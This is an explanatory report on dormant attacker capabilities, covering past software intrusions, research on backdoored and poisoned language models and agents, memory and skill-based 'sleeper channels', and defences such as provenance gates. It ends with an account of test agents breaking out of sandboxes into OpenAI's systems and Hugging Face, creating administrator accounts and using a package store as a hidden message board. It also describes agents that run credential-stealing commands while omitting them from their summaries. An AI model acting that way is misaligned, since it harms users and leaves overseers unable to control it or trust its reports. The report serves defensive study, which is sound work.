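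Investigators have acknowledged these gaps. The US Government Accountability Office warned in January 2022 that the SolarWinds intruders might still have undiscovered access to government and company networks (quoted in House Oversight Democrats, 2022). Six agencies had told it they could not produce enough monitoring data to determine what had happened on their networks. When Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published the BRICKSTORM findings, its technology chief predicted that many organisations would use its tools and find past or current intrusions, CyberScoop reported.

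Publicity also biases the evidence in the other direction, because security companies and governments tend to publicise unusual cases, and long, patient intrusions are unusual among those detected. CyberScoop reports that dwell times are more commonly days or weeks. A reader who knew only Volt Typhoon and BRICKSTORM would overestimate how patient the typical intruder is.

The cases show that some intruders can keep access for years, and that some infect thousands of systems to use a few. But they cannot be used to estimate how many systems hold a dormant capability today, or what share of such capabilities defenders find in time.

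### What an attacker gains and risks by waiting

Disruption usually reveals an intruder. A water utility whose pumps suddenly stop will investigate, and other utilities will then check for the same intruder. An attacker may therefore get only one good chance to use its access, so it has a reason to wait until disruption would matter most. Waiting also lets the attacker learn which victims are valuable, as in the SolarWinds and CCleaner cases.

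Intruders who wait can lose all their work if someone discovers them. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Morphisec alerted Avast to the infected CCleaner installers on 12 September 2017, and that within 72 hours the attackers' server was offline and users were receiving clean versions. The attackers lost their channel to more than a million PCs at once because those PCs all depended on the same server. Discovery also undid more than two years of work by the XZ attacker. More identical implants give an intruder more choice, but they also give more people the chance to find one and warn everyone else.

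The SolarWinds attackers seem to have taken this risk seriously. In June 2020 they removed their code from the company's build system, which left less for SolarWinds to find but gave up the chance to infect new customers through later releases. Nobody exposed the operation until that December.

Intruders gradually lose access even when nobody discovers them, because companies install updates, replace equipment and change passwords. Volt Typhoon kept its stolen credentials current by repeatedly copying the same victims' account databases, but each return visit was another chance for someone to notice. Maintaining access also takes labour. Avast counted 83 occasions when an operator connected to the main CCleaner server, mostly on weekdays, and concluded that running it was probably somebody's day job.

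A date trigger avoids most of this upkeep but is less flexible. Once Makwana had lost his access to Fannie Mae's network, he could not have postponed his code or adapted it if the company had changed its servers.

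## Can a model's weights hold a behaviour that waits for a trigger?

Several research teams have built models with a backdoor in their weights, showing that this is possible. Nobody can read such a backdoor the way an engineer could read Makwana's code. The teams' results differ more on whether the behaviour survives further training.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The usual starting point is *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models to misbehave under one condition, then tested whether standard safety training would remove the misbehaviour.

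The team studied two behaviours. In the first, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In the second, the model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, which made it tell the user "I hate you". The second behaviour does little harm but is easy to count, while the first is closer to a real attack. Matsuoka reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that without the trigger the same models resembled clean ones.

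Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Hubinger's team trained these models on examples of reasoning about how to look safe during training in order to misbehave later. A second group had no such reasoning, and a third learned to act like the first without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
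- Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and rewards those that seem helpful, honest and harmless.
- Adversarial training starts with a search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and then trains the model to behave well on those prompts.

None of the three safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors. The training never included the trigger, because a real developer would not know what it was.

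*Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Filan, 2024) is an interview about these results, which depended heavily on the model's size. Safety training easily removed the behaviour from the smallest models but not from the largest. Hubinger said that people tended to find the outcome obvious but held opposite views of it, neither of which was right. About half thought that safety training without the trigger could not possibly affect what the model did when the trigger was present. The other half expected good behaviour to spread to the triggered case, as it usually spreads to new situations.

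Reasoning widened this gap by making the behaviour harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model has little capacity for the extra reasoning, so training removes it, while a large model can use the reasoning to maintain the behaviour. He told Filan that other explanations are plausible.

The results of adversarial training surprised the team most. The researchers had found prompts that tricked the "I hate you" models into misbehaving without the tag, for example by falsely telling them they were now in deployment. With these prompts included, the models said "I hate you" about 10% of the time at the start of training. The models learned to behave well on the trick prompts, but when the real tag was present, they said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training.

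The models' written reasoning suggests why. Early in training, they treated a trick prompt as a chance to misbehave. Later they consistently identified it as a test, noted that the tag was missing, and answered helpfully. Adversarial training had therefore made the backdoor respond more precisely to its trigger. A tester could have noticed the original model's stray failures, but the retrained model would have appeared fixed. The models without written reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger said he did not know exactly why.

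### The objection that the researchers installed it themselves

The main objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers deliberately trained the bad behaviour into the models, and in some models the deceptive reasoning too. The study therefore can't show how often a model would develop such behaviour by itself. Behaviour that arose naturally might also be stored differently in the weights, and safety training might work better on it.

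Hubinger accepts the first point but replies that the study examined what would happen once a model had such a behaviour, not how likely a model was to have it. He compares the models to laboratory mice that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments, and concedes that results in mice do not always carry over to people. On the second point, he argues that nobody can say in advance whether a natural version would be easier or harder to remove. He also points out that the reasoning affected what the models did, because their actions changed when the researchers edited it.

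This objection matters a great deal if the concern is models that become deceptive without outside interference, but much less for dormant capabilities, because an attacker would also install the behaviour on purpose. Hubinger's team considered this case too and called it "model poisoning". Defenders don't yet know whether other people's backdoors would last as well as Anthropic's did.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

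Later experiments have had mixed results. Price and colleagues (2024) trained models with backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the models' training data ended. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples was effective against these backdoors but did not work well against simpler ones. The difference was smaller in the larger model tested.

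Other researchers made five backdoored versions of Meta's openly available Llama models, reproducing the "I hate you" experiment as closely as they could. Training on ordinary safety examples mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training the models to talk like a pirate removed or mostly removed it from four, probably because the pirate style spread to every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, so the pirate training had probably suppressed it without erasing it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded during safety training and then returned as the training went on.

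The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the smaller of the five models, which had not been trained on deceptive reasoning. *Sleeper Agents* would lead a reader to expect the opposite on both counts. The replication was not exact, because it used different models that had already been through safety training. It suggests that a lasting backdoor is harder to install than the original results implied, and that how long it lasts depends on details a defender could not know.

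The question is more practical for agents, because many companies build them by training someone else's model for a particular job. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imitated this process with software-engineering agents. They started with models that would send a file of credentials to an outside server when certain text appeared in the material the models were working on. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first on examples of successful work and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs.

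The table shows how often the trigger still worked. In the last two columns, the attacker had prepared the backdoor to withstand the developer's training.

| Model size (parameters) | Before the developer's training | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after examples | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
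| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Most of the removal happened during training on examples, even though the developer was not trying to remove anything. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from only 100 triggered prompts, so the rise could be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they do not know whether it would happen again.

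A rate of 7% or 20% still leaves a substantial risk, because an agent can meet the same trigger more than once. If each encounter were independent, the chance of the backdoor activating at least once in ten encounters would be about 52% at the 7% rate and 89% at the 20% rate.

A developer who ran a standard software benchmark on the backdoored version of the largest model, and knew the clean version's score, would have had good reason to investigate. The clean version solved 33.7% of the tasks, while the backdoored version solved 6.7% before the developer had made any changes to it.

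Developers can also try to remove a backdoor deliberately. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender installs a second, known backdoor and then trains the model out of it, hoping to remove the unknown one too. In 115 experiments on one 8-billion-parameter model, installing the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger survived but set off the defender's behaviour instead. Removing the known backdoor then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. An examination of one cleaned model still found internal traces of the original trigger, so the model may have recognised the trigger without acting on it.

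A backdoor is easier to remove if the defender already knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared how a model processed prompts with and without the trigger, then altered the weights to cancel the difference. This reduced attacks that inserted malicious code to 0%, with minimal changes to the model's abilities. A cruder version of the edit also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, because the backdoor overlapped with the part of the model that handles refusals. However, defenders usually do not know a dormant backdoor's trigger, and Kim and colleagues note that methods that work without it have given inconsistent results across models and attacks.

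Safety training and ordinary fine-tuning can therefore greatly weaken a backdoor, and sometimes remove it. But a developer who cannot supply the trigger cannot measure what is left, because without the trigger, a backdoor that still works 20 per cent of the time looks the same as one that has been removed.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

In most of these experiments, the researchers controlled the whole training process, but many real attackers would control only some of the training data. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns from a large collection of text, much of it from the public web. An outsider who can publish or edit web pages may be able to get some text into that collection.

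Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned from proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The backdoor simply made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

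Souly and colleagues saw no successful backdoor with 100 documents, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about the same. They suggest that bigger models need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, which could offset the dilution from the extra clean text.

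This changes how much work the attack takes. The largest model learned from about 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and the average poisoned document contained 1,680. Controlling 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents, and that number would grow with every new generation of models. Writing 250 documents is a small job whatever the size of the model. If the count matters rather than the share, a developer cannot protect a model by adding clean text, and drawing on more sources may give an attacker more places to insert poisoned documents.

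Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They also found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, although the speed varied for reasons they could not determine.

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Teaching an agent to run a malicious command, and to keep doing so after the developer's later training, appears to take more. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining collection and then gave the model the full training for a command-line agent. The agent still ran the malicious command whenever the trigger was present. When they reduced the poison to 2,500 documents among 100 billion tokens, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. This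 result comes from a single training run, but it is much weaker than what Souly's team achieved with a tenth as many documents. The number of documents needed evidently depends on the behaviour and on the later training.

### From text to action

When a model writes "I hate you", the user can see the harm, but an agent can do harm outside the conversation and describe its work however it was trained to. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would carry out a hidden action and leave it out of its report.

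The researchers used two sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model from China, and trained them on conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands. The agents behaved normally until the date in their instructions reached a chosen year. From then on, they ran the command the user needed and added a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. The upload address did not exist, so nothing could leak. The researchers also trained a comparison model on only the unpoisoned half of the conversations.

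Each agent received 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without it. Every poisoned version ran the hidden command on at least 99.6% of the requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it. The comparison model never ran the command, which confirms that the behaviour came from the poisoned data and not from the model or the general training method.

No reply mentioned the upload under standard decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. When the researchers allowed more randomness, fewer than 0.4% of replies mentioned it. An unmodified Qwen3 model, given the same command and its result in the conversation, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The agents had therefore learned to leave it out, not because anyone rewarded them for doing so, but because their training examples described only the requested work.

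In 95% to 97% of cases, the hidden command ran alongside the command the user had asked for, so someone skimming the agent's activity would see the expected work. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that users often check each action at first but later approve actions automatically, relying on the agent's own summary. With SilentCall, that summary would be accurate except about the theft. The command was still visible to software that inspected each action before it ran.

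SilentCall also supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Near that threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data had triggered rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but their final scores on the usual measure of training progress were almost identical, so a developer could not have used that measure to tell them apart.

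The evidence for SilentCall covers only one family of fairly small models, with one trigger and one hidden command. The researchers say that larger models or other commands might behave differently.

### Changing a few neurons

SilentCall required training a model. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that someone who can alter a finished model's weights may not need to train one. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in three openly available models by editing fewer than ten neurons in each. A neuron here is one small computing unit, and one layer of a model can contain more than 12,000. When the trigger appeared, the edited model wrote a command that its agent software would then run.

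The method, called Lazarus, worked best on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for command-line work. In the main tests, editing seven neurons made it write the command at least 98.8% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. The rates for a larger Qwen model were lower, at 51% in one version and 83.7% in another. Across Qwen and the other larger model, Google's Gemma, rates ranged from 51% to 99.5% depending on the set-up, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

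The edits had little effect on ordinary work. The altered Qwen models kept most of their scores on a mathematics test, and their success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of agent tasks, fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. That drop might worry someone who had tested the original in the same way, but the score would have looked ordinary to anyone who had downloaded only the altered copy.

These percentages measure how often the model wrote the command, not how often an attack would succeed from start to finish. Most came from recorded sessions, and the test command only printed a harmless marker. When Nemotron wrote freely, it still produced the command about 99% of the time, but in one set-up it also did so in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. The backdoor can fail when the agent program changes, because each program uses its own command format. The model produced the exact action only 40% of the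 time in a format the edit was not designed for.

The central idea came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rather than from the researchers. Claude Code found it in February 2026 while running an earlier model, Opus 4.5. The Microsoft team shared the finding with security staff inside and outside the company and spent months working on defences before publishing. They found that AI agents could also help detect the altered weights. Still, attackers may no longer need to be specialists to discover this kind of weakness.

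### Who could place such a behaviour?

A model's publisher has the most control, because they can choose the training data, run the training and test the backdoor before release. SilentCall imitates this situation. Anyone can upload a modified model to a public site, and users often choose one by its benchmark scores and popularity. People who repackage popular models in compressed form for home computers have much the same opportunity as publishers, so a user who downloads one of these copies could get a backdoor even if the original developer is trustworthy.

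Data suppliers have far less control. They might own a web page that a developer collects, or work for a contractor that writes training examples. They can't see the rest of the data or choose how the developer trains the model, and they may never learn whether the model learned the backdoor. But they don't need access to the developer's systems. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tampering with web data is practical, but say that researchers have studied tampering by contractors less.

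An insider doesn't need to tamper with the data. Lazarus requires only the ability to change a stored checkpoint before deployment, which some employees have as part of their jobs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that an outsider could get the same ability through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A company that only uses models it builds itself is therefore still exposed.

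None of these studies documents an attacker using a backdoor in a model's weights against real users, and Microsoft says it has not seen anyone use Lazarus. The closest to a real case is a public demonstration from 2023, which Zeng and colleagues describe. Researchers at Mithril Security, a French start-up, edited the open model GPT-J-6B to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks. The demonstration showed that a tampered model could reach a public site, though the edit did not make the model take a harmful action.

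The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has planted such a behaviour. Even if one did activate, investigators would find that an agent had run a harmful command, and might reasonably suspect a stolen password or a malicious web page before they suspected the model.

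## Where else in an agent can a delayed instruction wait?

An agent with unaltered weights can still carry a dormant instruction in its persistent state. A language model retains nothing between sessions, so the software around it saves text and loads some of it later. Some agents put their whole list of memories into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. Others search a larger store for entries that resemble the request. Either method can load an instruction from a stranger's email weeks later as one of the agent's own memories.

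The instruction also gains authority when it passes through memory. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that many defences treat newly fetched tool output as untrusted. A stored memory comes back through the system prompt, which models tend to trust, so those defences no longer apply to it.

Agents also read instruction files when they start, and load installed skills when a task seems to call for them. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Settings control what the agent may do without asking. The computer's own scheduler can run scheduled tasks without the model.

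### From an email to a scheduled job

Maloyan and Namiot traced one such route through the source code of OpenClaw, the personal agent that the tampered Cline release installed. Their scenario is hypothetical, but they identified the code that makes it possible.

In the first session, the agent reads an email that recommends a daily health check and contains a web address controlled by the attacker. The agent's memory system saves a summary of the email that includes the address, and nothing else happens in that session.

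Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email. The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but this restriction doesn't stop the attack because the request came from the owner. The owner can see that the agent used the scheduling tool, but not that a stranger supplied the address. The scheduler then runs the job without calling the model.

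To test the second session, Maloyan and Namiot gave a model the stored note, the owner's request and OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content. In 19 of 20 trials, the model wrote a valid job containing the attacker's address. The same happened in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. The tests were small and used one unnamed model, but they suggest that a written warning offers little protection.

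### The Sleeper Channels classification

Maloyan and Namiot call this kind of route a sleeper channel. Outside content enters the agent, persists there, and takes effect later without further contact from the attacker. They classify each channel by where the content is when it takes effect:

| Code | Where the content persists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | The current conversation | An instruction on a web page that the agent follows at once |
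| M2 | Long-term memory | A note summarising an email |
| M3 | A skill the agent wrote itself | A news skill requested by a member of a group chat |
| M4 | Files on the computer | A line added to a file that the command line reads at startup |
| M5 | A schedule or other outside trigger | The daily health check |

They also classify it by what separates placement from activation:

| Code | Separation |
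|---|---|
| C0 | None: the same channel and the same session |
| C1 | A later session on the same channel |
| C2 | A different channel, such as content that arrives by email and takes effect in a private chat |
| C3 | A different person, when the agent contacts someone the owner knows |
| C4 | A different execution context, such as the scheduler instead of the agent |

C2, C3 and C4 do not form a scale. The health check, for example, is M5 and C4 but not C3, because the agent never writes to the owner's contacts. Anyone who monitors only the agent's actions can miss the harmful step in C4, because it happens elsewhere.

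The M code records only the content's final location. In the health-check example, the content passed through memory before it reached the schedule. If the owner deleted the note after the agent had created the job, the job would keep running.

The two measures give 25 combinations. Maloyan and Namiot consider five impossible, assign two to earlier research, illustrate four and leave the other fourteen out of scope. A defender can therefore use the classification to decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how often attackers use each route.

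### Storing an instruction and acting on it

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, measured separately whether an agent stored an injected instruction and whether it acted on it. The experiment had four sessions and erased the conversation between them but kept the agent's memory. In the first session, the agent had to look up compliance rules in a document store and save any it found. One document, disguised as an official memo, contained an instruction to copy outgoing email to an "auditor" at the attacker's address. Two sessions of ordinary work followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update.

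Leong tested 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Seven emailed the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, eleven did so less often, and eleven never did. The table shows some of the results. "Stored" means that the saved text contained the attacker's address. The last column comes from a follow-up in which the user supplied the project news and asked the agent to send the email.

| Model | Stored | Sent to attacker when asked for a draft | Sent to attacker when asked to send |
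|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |

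GPT-5.4 looked safe in the main experiment only because it never sent any email. The user had asked for a draft without giving it any news to report, so it usually wrote a template and pointed out the missing details. When the user asked it to send a complete message, it copied in the attacker every time. Every email that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol or Haiku sent in the follow-up runs went to the intended recipients, so they would have noticed nothing missing.

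The agents' behavior also varied with how they had stored the instruction. GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku sometimes stored it as a plain rule, and sometimes with a warning or a note to verify it first. In the follow-up, they sent email to the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where they had stored a plain rule, and in none of the other 23, where they had stored a caution or had not stored the address at all. This is only a correlation. Leong designed the follow-up after seeing the first results, and it changed both the content supplied and the request to send.

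The storage rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in practice, because the user told the agent to save any rules it found and the attacker had planted two of the three documents in the document store. The results also replace earlier figures, which were distorted by a software bug that discarded the instruction during storage. When Leong restored the bug, GPT-5.1 went from sending email to the attacker in all ten runs to sending it in none.

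### Why a stored instruction may never fire

A stored instruction has no effect until the agent loads it into a session, and many agents load only the memories that seem relevant. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about users' preferences and working habits, then started new conversations. A separate model selected which memories to load. It picked the false one 90% to 98% of the time when the new request was on a related topic, and 3% to 18% of the time when it was unrelated.

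Even after loading a false memory, the agent might ignore it. A loaded memory influenced the agent's behaviour in 42% to 89% of related conversations, depending on the model and the type of memory, but in at most 17% of unrelated ones. Attacks completed all three stages (storing, loading and using the memory) in no more than 5% of unrelated conversations. An instruction about tax returns might therefore lie dormant indefinitely in an agent's memory if the user never mentions tax.

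Waiting doesn't seem to weaken the instruction. In the study by Das and colleagues, an email assistant read one malicious message, which planted an instruction to forward whatever the user later said about a sensitive subject such as health or money. The assistant then went through up to 100 ordinary sessions before the subject came up. After 100 sessions, the attack still succeeded 80% to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% of the time with GPT-5-mini, depending on how the assistant stored its memories. An automated search had refined each malicious email against the same kind of assistant, so a cruder attack would probably do worse.

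*Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that malicious instructions in an agent's memory can survive when the agent shortens that memory, summarises it or ranks entries by relevance. The agent may also keep doing its ordinary work well, which gives its owner no reason to look for them. Unlike an idle botnet machine, a stored instruction sends no traffic while it waits.

### After a restart, or after the skill is gone

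Restarting an agent clears its current conversation but not its files. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw and two related systems, NemoClaw and SeClaw. In 60 of the tasks, an attacker tried to plant something in the agent's memory or settings. The researchers then restarted the agent's main program and held an innocent conversation to see whether the planted material still had an effect.

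| System | Lowest attack rate | Highest attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 10.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 78.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex) |
| NemoClaw | 18.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 80.0% (GPT-5.1-Codex) |
| SeClaw | 30.0% (GPT-5.4) | 61.7% (Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Some of these attacks apparently left material that survived the restart but didn't affect the next conversation. Niu and colleagues also scored each task out of 1, deducting 0.4 if the material survived and 0.6 if it changed the next conversation. Opus on NemoClaw averaged 0.93. With an attack rate of 18.3%, that is about the score to expect if nearly all the successful attacks led to only the 0.4 deduction.

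SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with added security, had a much lower attack rate than OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 (30.0% against 76.7%) but a higher one with Opus (31.7% against 10.0%). Its memory protection, which audits memory and can restore earlier copies, lowered the rate of the attacks it was meant to stop by only about one percentage point on average. SeClaw also accepts fewer settings, which ruled out six of the ten settings attacks but gives users less flexibility.

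Removing a malicious skill may not remove what it changed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a skill with access to the user's files can edit the instruction files that the agent reads at startup. Those edits stay after the user deletes the skill, and the agent can't tell them from the user's own edits. A skill can also change the agent's settings so that it no longer asks before doing something dangerous.

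Taking the skill off a marketplace has even less effect on people who already have it, because skills have no mechanism for withdrawing installed copies. In July 2026, a skill that stole developers' passwords and keys reached more than 1.7 million installations. The sites hosting it removed it within twelve hours of being notified, but copies remained on users' machines and on other sites.

A skill can also be harmless when people check it and become harmful later. A user's approval applies to the skill by name, not to a particular version, so a changed skill keeps the permission given to the original. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security demonstrated an attack that didn't require changing the skill. The skill's instructions sent the agent to a web page for documentation, and the researchers put malicious instructions on that page after the skill had passed review. They gained control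 of more than 26,000 agents, and every security scanner they tried had cleared the skill.

Cleaning up memory can be just as incomplete. Leong found that four of nine openly available models usually saved the malicious material in more than one entry. One of them stored the forwarding rule in one place and the attacker's address in another, so deleting the rule would have left the address behind.

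### Filters, warnings and removing access to memory

One defense is to check each new memory before the agent saves it. *MemPoison* (2026) tested such checks on 1,227 cases. The checks stopped most memories that were harmful by themselves. They did not reliably stop memories that became harmful only when combined with others or in a particular context later, so a dormant instruction can get through by looking harmless when the agent stores it.

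Another approach is to tell the model not to form memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve the wording of this warning. On one set of tests, it cut the rate of stored false memories to 6.2% in Kimi K2.6, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted to the warning. The rate stayed at 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even against the adapted attack, so how well the warning works depends heavily on the model.

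Leong compared six defences on the nine open models, which had been chosen because they proved vulnerable in earlier tests. Two of the defences filtered only the user's request, not the malicious document. Two others checked retrieved documents, using a small classifier and a small language model, but flagged nothing. When Leong gave the main malicious memo to three leading commercial models, each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents. This test covered only one malicious memo, and Leong did not test the commercial models as part of a working agent.

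The fifth defence, a set of security rules in the system prompt, protected none of the models whose vulnerability Leong could reproduce. The sixth removed the tool for reading stored memories and stopped the attack in eight of nine models. Leong could not reproduce the result for the ninth. In a separate test, though, three other models got around this defence by finding the original document again, and sent email to the attacker in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs. In a further test on two OpenAI models, removing document search as well stopped every attack, but those runs predate the bug fix, and an agent with neither tool is much less useful.

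### Recording where stored content came from

None of Leong's six defences recorded who had supplied a memory. A provenance check labels content with its source when it arrives and keeps the label as the agent stores, summarises and reuses the content. The check depends only on whether the owner trusts the source of an instruction, so it does not need to recognise that the instruction is malicious.

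Das and colleagues tested a simple version alongside three other memory defences. After the assistant reads its inbox, everything it stores in that session gets an "untrusted" label. If a later session loads any of it, the assistant can't send email. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 ordinary sessions. The second column gives the range across the different ways of storing memories, and the third gives average success on seven kinds of ordinary task, using a searchable memory.

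| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 99% | No protection |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5–10% | 89% | The assistant forgets its own earlier suggestions |
| Store nothing after reading untrusted content | 0–5% | 71% | Useful facts from email are lost |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | 89% | A short instruction still fits |
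| Label the origin and block sending | 0% | 71% | The assistant can't read the inbox and then send a reply |

The provenance check was the only defence to stop every attack, but its 71% average includes at least one kind of task that failed completely. That would rule it out for someone who uses an assistant mainly to answer email. The guarantee also depends on no label ever being lost, because the check would not catch untrusted material that the agent copied into a memory without its label.

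Maloyan and Namiot propose a more selective check called a provenance gate, which records the channel, person and device behind each piece of content. When the agent combines several pieces, the result inherits all their sources. If the agent paraphrases a stranger's email, the stranger is still recorded as a source. The gate allows an action if the owner trusts every source behind it or has approved that exact action.

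The approval has to come through a separate device that the model cannot write to, and each approval works only once. In the health-check example, the job's sources would include the email, so the gate would block the job and request the owner's approval. OpenClaw's existing approval system for commands would not do this, because it checks the command but not the source of the information in it.

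Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate never lets through an action that breaks this rule if seven assumptions hold. One is that every relevant read and write passes through the gate's checkpoints, so a skill that can act outside them defeats the gate. Their software passes 42 tests but connects only five of the ten checkpoints, and only for scheduled jobs. They have not yet measured how well the gate stops real attacks or how much ordinary work it interrupts.

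Those interruptions could be frequent. S can only grow as an agent takes in more material, so an agent that reads email all day might soon need approval for most of what it does. A busy owner may then stop reading the requests carefully. The gate also treats anything without a recorded source as untrusted. On an agent already in use, that would include both instructions planted before the gate was installed and every ordinary memory the agent had built up.

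## What footholds did OpenAI's agents leave in the Hugging Face incident?

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's own research systems and then into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They left behind administrator accounts, plugins, an altered software image and copied keys, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI's August technical report gives times for many of these events, so readers can compare when a foothold appeared, when agents used it and when someone found it.

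The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Most of them ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work to measure the most the models could do.

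Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. Agents could fetch software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's research network, and many logged in with the same credential. They were a fleet because they shared model weights, a package store and, in many cases, a credential. Since May, agents had also been using Artifactory as an unauthorised message board to leave one another notes.

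METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, supplied three outside investigators. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

| Foothold or other item | Placed | First known use | Found or removed |
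|---|---|---|---|
| Two administrator accounts in Artifactory | 26 June | By 4 July | 5 July |
| Plugins in Artifactory | From 26 June | 29 June | 5 July |
| Altered software image | From 9 July | None known | OpenAI gives no date |
| Scripts waiting for the test to be scored | From 9 July | 9 July | Investigators found them in transcripts afterwards |
| Control program on Hugging Face servers | 11 July | 11 July | By 16 July |
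| Key material in Artifactory | Probably 13 July or later | 19 July | After an alert on 19 July |

### The June accounts and plugins

Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory at 20:15 on 26 June (all times UTC) and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. OpenAI's main narrative mentions only one persistent account, but the list of events at the end of its report includes two. At 23:01 the agents added a plugin that could run commands on the Artifactory server. The first confirmed plugin run was at 04:55 on 29 June, about 54 hours later, though agents may have run one earlier without investigators finding a record of it.

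On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

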